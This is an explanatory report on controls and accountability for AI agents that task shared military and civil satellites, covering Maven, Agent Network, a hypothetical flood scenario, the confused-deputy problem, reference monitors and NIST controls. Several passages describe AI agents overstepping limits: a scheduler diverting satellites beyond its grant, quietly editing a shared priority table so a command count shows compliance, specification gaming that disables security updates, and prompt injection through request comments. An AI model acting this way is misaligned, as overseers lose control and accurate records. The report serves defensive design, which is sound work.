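# Institutional controls and accountability for AI access to critical government infrastructure

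## How shared satellites and command staff are directed, and where AI has entered

Governments and armed forces depend on shared infrastructure, meaning satellites, communications links and headquarters staff that many organisations use. An imaging satellite may photograph a port for a navy on one pass and a forest fire for a civil agency on the next. Demand always exceeds capacity, so somebody has to decide whose need comes first. People used to make nearly all of these decisions, but software now makes a growing share. Institutional controls are the laws, approval procedures and technical limits that keep this software within the choices authorised people have made. Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences when those controls fail.

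### Flying a satellite, tasking it and sharing out what it provides

People do three different things with a working satellite, and different people usually decide each.

A satellite's operators fly it, which the US military calls spacecraft operations. *Satellite Operations* (2014), an Air Force Space Command instruction, defined this work to include reading the craft's condition by radio, sending it commands, manoeuvring it and maintaining it. One organisation at a time holds what the instruction called satellite control authority, and it hands that authority to the next holder by a documented transfer. The holder need not employ the operators. Under the instruction, the Air Force's space acquisition centre could own a satellite and keep control authority over it while another organisation's operators sent the commands, provided the two had signed a memorandum. The instruction predates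 the Space Force and today's US Space Command, so the offices have changed their names and some of their duties, but the work is still divided this way.

They also task it, which means telling a satellite or other sensor what to observe and when. Commands and agencies send in requests, collection managers rank them, and operators turn the ranked list into instructions for the payload (the camera, radar or radio that the satellite was built to carry). The commander or intelligence body that the sensor serves usually decides what it observes, and the crew carries out the decision. Law can limit the choice. For example, Air Force Space Command's staff had to check whether imaging over US territory needed a special memorandum, even when the purpose was only to calibrate the instrument.

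Finally, they decide who gets its bandwidth or may see its imagery. On a military system, a command normally sets the priorities, while on a contracted commercial system the company may set many of them itself. These choices seldom look like decisions. *Decisions without deciders*, an opinion essay in The Space Review, lists the forms they take: priority settings, service tiers, limits on where a service works, thresholds for releasing images, and rules for whose traffic slows first. It concludes that a company using ordinary contractual discretion can determine which military formation stays connected, but it cites no case where that happened.

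The division matters for AI because a system with no access to a satellite's thrusters can still deny someone use of the satellite by pointing the camera elsewhere or lowering that user's priority.

### Chains of command, staffs and liaison officers

A chain of command is the line of superiors and subordinates along which valid orders pass. In the United States it runs from the president through the defence secretary to the head of a combatant command, one of 11 headquarters that each cover a region or a kind of task, and then down to the assigned units. An order is valid because the person giving it has authority over the person receiving it, so a colonel in a neighbouring command cannot order a satellite's crew to do anything, however good the colonel's reasons. Satellite units answer to one organisation that prepares the crews and another that decides how to use them. In 2014 the head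 of Air Force Space Command organised, trained and equipped the crews, but supplied their services "at the timing and tempo directed by" the head of US Strategic Command.

Commanders work through a staff of officers and civilians who collect information, draft plans, compare options and make recommendations. Decisions formally belong to the commander, but a commander with little time sees the options the staff has chosen to present, which gives the staff a good deal of influence.

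Commands and agencies send liaison officers to one another to pass on and explain requests. For example, a disaster agency's liaison officer at a satellite operations centre can tell the duty officer that a valley has a hospital in it, which the request form did not mention, and can report back that cloud will spoil the next pass. She usually cannot order anyone there to retask the satellite. Someone in the satellite unit's own chain of command accepts or refuses her agency's request.

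### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human input between steps. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States set out the usual components: a central large language model, tools, outside data, a memory and a planning process. The language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that can interpret instructions and work out a plan. Unlike generative AI that produces text or images for a person to use, an agent acts on its own output. Designers give an agent a goal, the conditions that trigger it, and privileges on other systems. Some agents can also create other agents to handle parts of a job.

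The agent typically has to choose the steps toward its goal. The agencies' example of a goal is "minimise downtime for this server", and a satellite counterpart might be to keep every priority target in view. Older scheduling software, by contrast, applies a fixed table of rules, so the same inputs produce the same actions.

### What the US military has fielded

The United States has published more than most countries about its use of AI in military command. Its largest such system in use is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the Pentagon. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to have software detect and tag objects in footage from drones, aircraft and satellites. It has since become a shared map that combines many feeds, tracks targets and recommends available weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*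 (2026).

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the sequence in March 2026. A user clicks on an object in an image to mark it as a detection. The detection enters a workflow, the system generates possible courses of action, and officials use it to work out which asset would best deal with the target. They select an approach and act on it from the same screen. Choosing an asset also allocates a scarce resource, since an aircraft sent to one target is unavailable for another. In Stanley's account, people still make the selection, from options the software helped arrange.

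The military was using Maven in every combatant command by March 2026, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. He linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. On 1 October a new licence opened the system to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). These figures come from officials and count people with access or some use, but they do not measure how often a recommendation changed what a commander did.

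Command staff also use AI agents through the same platform. US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo for the other commands. In the first two weeks of the Iran campaign, its data specialists built roughly 33 applications inside Maven, using a Palantir product that coordinates agents. One summarised diplomatic cables about access, bases and overflight. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the previous 24 hours for the commander, which had taken four or five people hours. About half of the applications remain in use. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relays this account from one official's interview with one outlet, without independent confirmation. The tools the official described summarise, forecast and fill gaps in data. He described none that moves an aircraft by itself, but said that many details remain classified.

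On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the administration and oversight of Maven to move from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to a programme office under Stanley. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) describes the order; CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and decision-makers. Feinberg also moved the job of authorising official, the person who formally accepts a system's security risks, to the department's research and engineering office. He told the department to make Maven a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. Harper, writing eight days before that deadline, mentioned the instruction but did not report that it had been carried out.

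It is harder to establish how far Maven directs operations rather than just displaying them. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. But in DefenseScoop's report on the directive, a former official warned that the new status could in theory let Maven grow from a platform for sharing information into one for command and control, which the official called fundamentally different. The Pentagon declined to say whether Maven will become the centrepiece of CJADC2.

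### What remains in development or on paper

Maven mostly helps people choose. The programme closest to an AI that redirects satellites by itself is Oversight, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA's programme page, *Oversight*, describes software that would keep "custody" of up to 1,000 targets from space, which means tracking each target's location accurately enough for the mission. It would manage the available satellite hardware, with the human operator "overseeing at an aggregate level". The operator would therefore monitor the whole constellation's performance rather than approve each change of tasking. DARPA wants to automate this work because of its scale, and the programme manager told SpaceNews that relying on individual ground station operators adds a great deal of delay and makes the data less useful in the field.

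Based on public evidence, Oversight is not operational. DARPA (2023) aimed to have its capabilities ready for integration into orbiting spacecraft by fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. ASDNews' *BAE to Advance Autonomous Space-Based Surveillance Technology for DARPA* (2025) reported BAE Systems' $16 million contract for the second phase only in December 2025, after a first phase in simulation. DARPA had planned a year for the second phase, so the work would probably continue past the original target date.

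Autonomous Warfare Command is further off. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that the last new US command was Space Command in 2019. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a planning memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working capability. A new combatant command needs legislation from Congress, but the memo's signatories wrote that the secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress passed none. Their mission statement concerns unmanned systems and does not mention satellites. But drones need communications links, so the command would probably be another large user of shared bandwidth.

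### An order to hurry and advice to go slowly

Hegseth set the direction for this work in a memo to senior leaders and combatant commanders on 9 January 2026. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, was to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which an AI system does what its operators intend. He wanted new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he ordered a board to meet monthly with power to waive requirements that do not come from statute. Agent Network is one of the seven lead projects, which the department also listed in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. It is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out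 the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. In April the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, announced its own strategies in *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*.

In May the six cyber agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. One of the six, the US National Security Agency, is part of the Pentagon, which has ordered its commanders to build agents for battle management. Read plainly, the advice rules such agents out, but only the order is binding. The advice may also loosen with time. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described lower-risk uses as the place to begin before expanding an agent's autonomy.

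The oversight arrangements tend to favour speed. In January, Hegseth told Stanley's office to measure how quickly the lead projects deploy AI, and in March that office took over Maven. He also told the research and engineering office, which now accepts Maven's security risks, to set up the board that waives requirements. The arrangement can fairly be defended on the grounds that it puts responsibility in fewer hands, and Feinberg gave clear lines of accountability as one of his reasons for it.

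Treating satellite scheduling as low-risk would not fully reconcile the order with the advice. Most schedule changes are probably low-risk, but an agent can make a trivial change and a grave one a minute apart, through the same software and with the same permission.

### An invented example: twelve satellites and a flood

The following case is invented and not based on any real constellation or incident. A defence ministry, a disaster agency and an ally share twelve imaging satellites. An AI agent, the scheduler, handles the satellites' tasking and changes it 2,000 times a day, or about once every 43 seconds.

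The partners have given the scheduler a standing grant to divert satellites. A grant is a limited, recorded and expiring delegation of permission to an agent, and diverting a resource means taking it off a use that an authorised person has assigned to it. The scheduler may divert one satellite at a time, for up to six hours, without asking anyone. About 40 requests a day exceed that limit, an average of one every 36 minutes.

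The defence ministry has assigned several of the satellites to watch a strait. A river then floods, and the disaster agency needs pictures of the water quickly. The scheduler turns the cameras on three satellites from the strait to the river, two more satellites than the grant allows. The crews keep flying all three in the same orbits, but the ministry now has a gap in its watch that none of its officers ordered.

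## What it means for an AI to redirect a resource

In the flood example, the defence ministry lost three satellites that none of its officers had agreed to give up. This could have happened in several ways, some of them lawful, and they call for different safeguards. Telling them apart requires distinguishing between authority, permission and influence.

### Authority, permission and influence

Authority is the right, under law or orders, to decide how people use a resource. Permission is what a computer system lets a user or an agent do. Influence is an effect on what somebody else decides. An admiral who has forgotten her password still has authority over the ministry's satellites but no permission to task them, while an intruder with her password has permission without authority. A weather forecaster has neither, but can influence the satellites' operators, who may point a satellite elsewhere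 if the forecast shows cloud over the strait.

An AI agent has no authority of its own, so it acts properly only when it stays within the permissions that someone with authority has granted it.

An AI redirects a resource when something the AI did or produced takes the resource away from its assigned use, and no authorised person independently decided on that particular change. A person decides independently if she considers the case, has information that does not come only from the AI, and can realistically refuse. If an AI recommends redirecting a satellite and an officer reads the recommendation, checks it and agrees, she has redirected the satellite herself, although the AI influenced her.

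Redirecting a resource is sometimes acceptable. When the scheduler moves one satellite for four hours under its grant, the partners have consented in advance. Durrett's *Autonomy On Orbit* recounts a real case from John Horack, who helped build NASA's Compton Gamma Ray Observatory. When a spacecraft detected a burst of gamma rays, an automated network estimated the burst's position, and some other spacecraft turned their telescopes towards it without waiting for instructions. Horack thinks astronomers can tolerate the occasional false alarm, but he called it "a whole different story" when satellites help prompt a military strike.

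### Four routes to a diversion

The most obvious way to redirect a resource is to command it directly. The agent commands the satellite to observe a different location, and the tasking log records the agent as the sender.

An agent can also use a valid grant for a purpose its grantors did not intend. Suppose the partners meant the scheduler's six-hour diversions only for emergencies but never wrote that down. The scheduler could then take a satellite off the strait every night to clear a backlog of routine crop surveys. Every command would fall within the grant's limits, so a check against those limits alone would pass them all.

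An agent can redirect satellites without sending commands by changing settings that other people and programs rely on. If it moves floods above maritime watches in a shared priority table, the planning software will turn the cameras toward floods the next time it runs, and the log will record routine commands from that software. A single edit can affect many satellites until someone notices it. The forms of hidden allocation that the Space Review essay lists, such as service tiers and thresholds for releasing images, are all settings of this kind.

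Finally, an agent can shape what people see so that they order the diversion themselves. It might leave the strait out of a summary, put it at the bottom of a list or report cloud over it. An officer then gives a valid order to turn the satellites to the river. The agent can do this without permission to control the satellites and without forging a message. An honest overestimate of the cloud would have the same effect.

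### Four causes behind any route

The route explains how a diversion happened but not why. Any of four causes could lie behind that change to the priority table.

One reason an AI agent might redirect a resource is error, by the agent or by the people who configured it. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication on AI agents, mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database.

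An insider can also misuse an agent's access. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, written by six cyber agencies, gives a hypothetical example in which an organisation grants an agent wide access so that it can install software updates. An employee asks the agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the employee is not in the group authorised to order the deletion.

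An outsider can also capture the agent by stealing its credentials or taking over a tool it relies on. Outsiders might also use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

The remaining cause is an agent that pursues its assigned goal past its limits. A scheduler told to fill as many requests as possible might favour flood monitoring because it can fill more requests with short passes over a river than with a long watch over a strait. It might then edit the priority table, which the partners had barred it from doing. The agencies warn that agents may bypass instructions to reach their objectives.

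The log entry could look the same in all four cases, so investigators would need to know what the agent had read and who had asked it for what. A fix for one cause may do nothing about the others. For example, new passwords will not correct a badly chosen goal.

### The confused deputy

An agent can divert a resource for someone who has no right to it, even if nobody has broken into the agent and it uses only permissions it holds. Norm Hardy, a computer engineer, named this problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a slightly altered story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

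Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a computer can run. The engineers had given the compiler a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging notes, and one named the billing file. The customer had no right to alter that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's licence and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

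Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held rights from two masters and had no way to keep them apart. (He called these rights "authority", but in the terms above they were permissions.) He could not blame any one line of code, because the code that wrote the debugging notes was correct until the engineers added the licence. Blocking the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, while blocking the whole directory would have stopped some legitimate requests.

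His solution was to have the customer pass the compiler a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and permits writing to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

The scheduler acts for three parties. A clerk at the disaster agency cannot move the ministry's satellites himself, but he can ask the scheduler to do it, and the tasking software may check only whether the scheduler has permission. Language models make the problem harder because requests and background information reach them as one body of text. If the comments box on a request form contains the words "the ministry has released these satellites", the scheduler may act on them.

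Confused deputies also leave misleading records. In another hypothetical example from the cyber agencies, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they record each action under the trusted agent's identity.

### Can an AI that only recommends redirect anything?

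Of the four routes, shaping what people see is the easiest to dispute, because one can argue that an AI that can only recommend leaves every decision to a person and so cannot redirect anything. This argument succeeds when a person decides each case, has independent information, and can realistically refuse the recommendation. The AI still has influence then, but no more than a good staff officer has.

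The Department of War's Agent Network project is a useful test case. The department said in its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, that the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It added that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The tool's main output is a choice of targets, but as with Maven, each choice also ties up shared resources.

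The evidence that a person will decide each case is an official assurance. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* dates the launch to 25 June 2026 and reports that the department spoke of keeping humans in "supervisory roles", but someone can supervise a process without deciding each case in it. Congress may not be able to check. Asked earlier in the year about AI in the Iran campaign, House Armed Services Committee chair Mike Rogers said he lacked the detail to know whether a person always took part in approving strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

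Independent information seems harder for a commander to get. The agents will read the systems she would otherwise consult and turn the contents into options. Her staff can still open the original images and reports, but that takes minutes or hours. The tool is meant to save that time, so the more thoroughly they check, the less they gain from using it. They could rely instead on the agents' past performance, if someone had measured it. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

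A commander may reject any option, but to do so sensibly she needs an alternative and enough time to examine the option, so refusal depends largely on workload. According to Just Security, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or roughly one every 86 seconds, which was ten times what it could process before Maven. Many people would have shared the work, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a target, but at that pace approvers might come to defer to the machine. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

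The argument shows only that an AI limited to recommendations cannot move a satellite without human involvement, and that an officer can stop it by refusing. This is a real safeguard, but it is less than the argument's defenders need, because the AI can still redirect a satellite through an officer who has no other information and no time to object. It is too early to know whether Agent Network will put commanders in that position. Its developer, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), plans to deploy the initial targeting agents within the project's first year.

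A tool can also recommend some actions and command others. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes plans by Scale AI, a contractor, for an "alerting" system. When a low-quality sensor picks up something odd, the system immediately tasks a better sensor to look. The human user receives only an alert, and by then the better sensor has already left whatever it was observing. The Agent Network announcement rules out autonomous strikes and target selection but does not mention sensor tasking.

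Even after a disaster, outsiders may be unable to establish how much an AI influenced a decision. On 28 February 2026, US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people. In July, Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) noted that reporting pointed to some role for AI systems but that the Pentagon had issued no official statement. The post argued that it was too narrow to ask only whether an AI had mistaken the school for a military target. AI is one part of a larger targeting system and can affect the outcome without making that mistake.

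### A satellite with nothing assigned to it

A well-known Chinese experiment tests the definition because an AI gave the commands but may not have diverted any resource. In 2023, researchers at Wuhan University let an AI on the ground direct a small imaging satellite, Qimingxing 1, for 24 hours without human orders, according to South China Morning Post's *China scientists carry out ‘rule-breaking’ AI experiment in space* (2023). The places it chose to observe included Patna, home to an Indian regiment that had fought Chinese troops, and Osaka, a Japanese port that US Navy ships sometimes visit. The AI controlled only the camera and could not change the satellite's orbit, according to BGR.

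The researchers wrote that their approach broke the existing rules of mission planning. They seem to have meant the convention that a satellite waits for an assignment. The abstract of their paper, *Semantic Description Driven Autonomous Mission Planning Method for QMX-1*, describes the work as a way to avoid wasting the satellite when no user has asked for an observation. The team built a database of places to observe and a planning method that picked high-value targets from it. The abstract does not mention the 24 hours or the two cities, so this report relies on the newspaper's account of the paper for those details.

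On this evidence, the AI did not redirect the satellite, because no authorised person had assigned it to anything else when the AI sent its direct commands. It would have redirected the satellite if a user's request had come in and it had kept the camera on Osaka. Some people may still object to an AI choosing what a state observes, even when it uses only spare capacity. A space scientist in Beijing asked the newspaper, "Do we really want the AI to decide what we see and hear?" Another, in Shanghai, was unworried because he expected human controllers to cut the AI off if it misbehaved.

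Satellites now make some of these choices on board. In July 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) began flight tests of a system called Dynamic Targeting on a commercial satellite. The satellite looked ahead along its path, analysed the images and decided where to point an instrument in under 90 seconds, without human involvement, according to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter*. JPL wants the system to avoid photographing clouds and to catch brief events such as eruptions. On a shared satellite, dropping one user's planned image to photograph an eruption for another would be a diversion. ScienceAlert reported that in 2026 another satellite, YAM-9, identified features such as railway hubs in its images from plain-language requests without checking with the ground, but that is a very different task from deciding whose image to take.

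AI has also begun to take over some satellite control. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit* (2026) describes a test in which a neural network steered a small satellite's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. The laboratory also tested a watchdog, meant to hand over to backup systems in unfamiliar situations, and guardrails, meant to step in near safety limits. Both ran in "shadow mode", which let engineers see how they would have responded without giving them control of the satellite.

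### An agent that follows bad instructions exactly

Suppose the partners had limited the scheduler to diverting one satellite per request. The disaster agency sends three requests, one for each stretch of the flooded river, and the scheduler diverts three satellites. The ministry can no longer watch the strait, even though the scheduler stayed within its instructions.

This is still redirection, since no one independently decided to move those satellites. The scheduler used a valid permission in a way the people who granted it did not intend. But it pursued its goal within its limits as written. The people who wrote those limits caused all three diversions by mistakenly allowing them.

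Whether an agent has exceeded its limits therefore depends largely on how its instructions were worded. The cyber agencies describe an agent that must maximise a system's running time and switches off security updates because they require restarts. They call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets its goal as written while defeating its purpose. The agent exceeded its limits if the operators had forbidden it to touch the updates, but if they had not thought to mention them, the operators made a mistake that the agent exposed.

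A human duty officer would probably telephone the ministry before moving a third satellite, whatever the rule said. The partners could tell the scheduler to do the same when a result looks odd, which would help in many cases. But an agent that departs from its instructions to serve what it thinks is their purpose can guess wrong, and the agencies list misreading human intent as a common risk. For a resource as scarce as a satellite, it seems safer to let the agent stop and ask than to let it reinterpret its own limits.

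### Two readings of the flood

The scheduler's actual grant allowed it to divert only one satellite at a time, yet three left the strait.

On one reading, the scheduler sent all three commands itself, though the grant covered only one. The scheduler had permission to send the other two, because the tasking software accepted them, but nobody had authorized them. This is the direct way to redirect a resource, and the log would show it clearly.

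On another reading, the scheduler diverted one satellite and then raised the flood's rank in the partners' shared priority table. Separate planning software applied the new ranking and pointed two more cameras at the river. Because the scheduler caused those two diversions by changing a setting, anyone who counted its commands would find only one and might conclude that it had stayed within its permissions.

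Tasking software that blocked the scheduler from making a second diversion would have stopped the extra commands, but not the change to the priority table.

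## Permissions an agent cannot change for itself

A control can stop both the extra commands and the change to the priority table only if it checks every action that can move a camera and the scheduler cannot alter the check or its own permissions. Computer scientists worked out these principles in the 1970s, partly for the US Air Force, and much of today's advice on AI agents applies their work.

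### A checkpoint for every request

In the early 1970s the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. It asked a panel of specialists how to do this safely, and James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) reported their conclusions. Ten Air Force organisations, including the Satellite Control Facility, had described their needs. Earlier defences mostly tried to keep outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write a program to disable the software meant to restrain him. An AI agent also has an account and can often write code, and it could cause the same trouble without being malicious.

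The panel recommended a reference monitor, which is a checkpoint between users or programs and everything they might use. It checks each request against a list of what that user or program may do. The list can be thought of as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted actions in each cell. The scheduler's row would let it read the satellites' schedules and propose diversions. It would also let the scheduler read the shared priority table, but not write to it.

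According to Anderson, a reference monitor must be tamper-proof, check every request, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If the scheduler can edit the checkpoint's list, it can remove its own limits. If it can change the priority table without passing the checkpoint, it can divert satellites despite those limits. The monitor must be small because nobody can confirm the first two conditions in a program too large to examine.

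A Honeywell system of the time failed on both coverage and size. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system to read and write data, and most of the operating system ran with the hardware check off. The operating system was also too large to serve as the checkpoint itself, since it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

The size condition also rules out using a large language model as the checkpoint, since nobody can test its response to every possible input. A rule that counts the diversions under way and refuses a second one needs only a little ordinary code. In the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, the six cyber agencies suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy. That agent would be a poor replacement for the checkpoint but a useful addition to it, since it might catch an odd request that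 a fixed rule would let through.

Testing a system by attacking it cannot show that the system is secure. The panel noted that every known team of friendly attackers had succeeded in breaking into its target. It argued that even if a team had failed, the system's security would have been unknown, because the attempt depended so much on the team's skill. The same caution applies to an AI agent that has passed a few weeks of testing.

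A reference monitor also depends on outside factors such as reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications, working hardware and trustworthy maintainers. Anyone who updates the monitor's code could insert a hidden way around it, so the panel wanted cleared staff to write that code in a secure setting. The same risk is a good reason not to let an AI coding agent change the code unless people review every line.

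### Small permissions and divided powers

A checkpoint enforces its list of permissions even if the list is badly drawn up. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) offers principles for drawing it up well. One is least privilege, which means giving each user and program only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine afterwards. Another is separation of privilege, which means requiring two keys for one action and giving them to different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception is enough to trigger it. The paper's examples include a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

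They also recommended listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. If the partners leave a legitimate action off the list of allowed actions, the checkpoint blocks it and somebody soon complains, whereas a harmful action missing from a list of forbidden ones goes through, perhaps unnoticed. Someone drafting a list of forbidden commands could easily overlook the priority table, because changing a setting does not look like commanding a satellite.

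Separation of duty is a bookkeeping rule that David Clark and David Wilson brought into computer security theory in 1987. It divides a job into steps and gives them to different people. A clerk who prepares a payment voucher may not issue the cheque for it, but may issue cheques for vouchers that colleagues prepared. Under this rule, an agent that proposes a diversion in the constellation should not also approve or send it. Two agents built on the same language model provide a weaker check than two clerks, because one misleading sentence in a request could fool both.

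These principles fail if the agent can change its own permissions, and it may be able to do so indirectly. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the problem with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever open a certain file, one has to check whether he has access today, whether he can change the list of people with access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on.

The partners need to ask the same questions about the scheduler. It may lack permission to divert a second satellite but be able to write to the file that stores its grant, access the account that issues grants, or create a helper agent that receives its own grant. In each case, the scheduler would stay within its limit only as long as it did not use that other permission.

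### What US government rules require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned these principles into numbered controls that federal agencies use to build their security plans. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes access enforcement (AC-3), separation of duties (AC-5), least privilege (AC-6) and the reference monitor (AC-25). According to the wording in Dispel's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls*, least privilege applies to both users and processes acting for them, so it covers AI agents without amendment.

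Some of the controls bear directly on the flood example:

- Dual authorisation, an optional addition to access enforcement, requires two authorised people to approve a command before it runs. In the explanation that G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reproduces, organisations should consider rotating the people involved to make collusion harder. They should also consider the risk of delay where an immediate response is necessary.
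- NIST lists dual authorisation separately for changes to a system's configuration. The partners could use that version to protect the priority table.
- Mandatory access control, another addition to access enforcement, stops a user or program that holds a privilege from passing it to others, as *AC-3 Access Enforcement*, a copy of the control's text, explains. This would prevent the scheduler from handing its permissions to a helper agent.
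- Separation of duties includes keeping the staff who administer access apart from the staff who administer audit records, according to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. Whoever widens the scheduler's grant then cannot also erase the evidence.

Agencies rate the damage a system's failure could do as low, moderate or high, and the number of these controls it must have depends on that rating. The U.S. Department of Education (2025), for example, applies access enforcement at all three levels but separation of duties and least privilege only at moderate and high. NIST's standard sets of controls omit dual authorisation for commands and the reference monitor, even at the high level, so an agency that wants them has to add them itself. It probably should do so for a shared satellite system.

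NIST has also begun adapting its controls to AI. In August 2025, it proposed versions for several kinds of AI system, including single agents and groups of agents (NIST, 2025). It then circulated an outline for predictive AI and asked for comments by 13 February 2026.

### Following one command to a satellite

Suppose the disaster agency wants a picture of a bridge on the flooded river, and a satellite watching the strait could take it. The command passes through seven steps, and at each one the partners have to decide which permissions the scheduler may hold.

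A clerk at the disaster agency requests the picture under his own identity. The scheduler may read the request but must never hold the clerk's credentials or be able to edit the request, because it could then create the demand that justifies a diversion.

The scheduler works out which satellite should take the picture and writes a proposal naming the satellite, the target, the start time, the duration and the grant it relies on. It may hold all the planning data it needs, and its designers can make it as capable as they like, because a proposal cannot move a satellite by itself. The scheduler must never have permission to send the proposal straight to a satellite.

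**Policy check.** The checkpoint, a separate program on a separate machine, compares the proposal with the grant. It counts the diversions under way from its own records and times them with its own clock. If one satellite is already diverted from its assigned use, the checkpoint refuses the proposal and refers it to a person. The scheduler may hold a copy of the rules so that it can avoid making proposals the checkpoint would refuse, but it must never be able to change the rules, grant, count or clock that the checkpoint uses.

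**Signature.** If the proposal passes, the checkpoint sends the command to a signing device, which uses a secret key to compute a short code from the command's exact contents. If one digit of the command changes, the code no longer matches. The scheduler may see the signed command but must never hold the key. It must also be unable to call the signing device directly, since an agent that can get anything signed is as dangerous as one with the key. If the scheduler could call it, the signing device would be a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

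A ground station sends the signed command to the satellite over a radio uplink. The scheduler may receive data on when each satellite comes into range and whether the transmission succeeded. It must never control the transmitter or any backup route, such as one engineers keep for repairs, because commands sent that way might skip the checkpoint.

In a common arrangement, the satellite uses its own copy of the key to recalculate each command's authentication code, and rejects the command if the codes do not match. It also checks a counter in the command, so that an attacker cannot record a valid command and transmit it again later. The scheduler may read the satellite's report of whether it accepted the command, but must never be able to replace the keys, reset the counter or turn authentication off.

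Software on the satellite then compares the command with fixed limits, such as how long the camera may run. When the diversion's six hours run out, the software can also return the camera to the strait without a command from the scheduler, unless a newly signed command arrives. The scheduler may read these limits but must never be able to change them or load new flight software.

A satellite normally has no data on what the other eleven are doing, so only the checkpoint on the ground can enforce the limit of one diversion at a time. When the AI is on the satellite, as in NASA's Dynamic Targeting tests, the ground checkpoint has no command to check, so the satellite needs its limits on board, in software that the AI cannot alter.

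US rules on satellite commands focus on authentication. Under the principles in Space Policy Directive 5, which President Trump signed in September 2020, operators should protect their command links with authentication or encryption. NASA's space system protection standard is stricter for the agency's own missions. It requires them to encrypt commands and at least authenticate those sent over any backup link.

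These measures mainly keep outsiders from commanding a satellite. A valid code shows that someone or something with access to the key approved the command, but not that the sender had authority to divert the satellite. If the scheduler holds the key, the satellite will accept both its authorised and unauthorised commands.

### What the six cyber agencies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published the six agencies' guidance on 1 May 2026. It sorts the risks of AI agents into five kinds.

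Privilege risks arise when an agent has too much access or someone steals its identity. For example, a calendar assistant has too much access if it can read everybody's meetings but needs only those of the person asking.

Design and configuration risks are weaknesses that people build in before the agent starts work. The agencies imagine a customer-support agent that checks its permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on the result. In their example, an attacker takes over a scheduling component from an outside supplier. The agent can still use account functions that should have required a new check each time, and the attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

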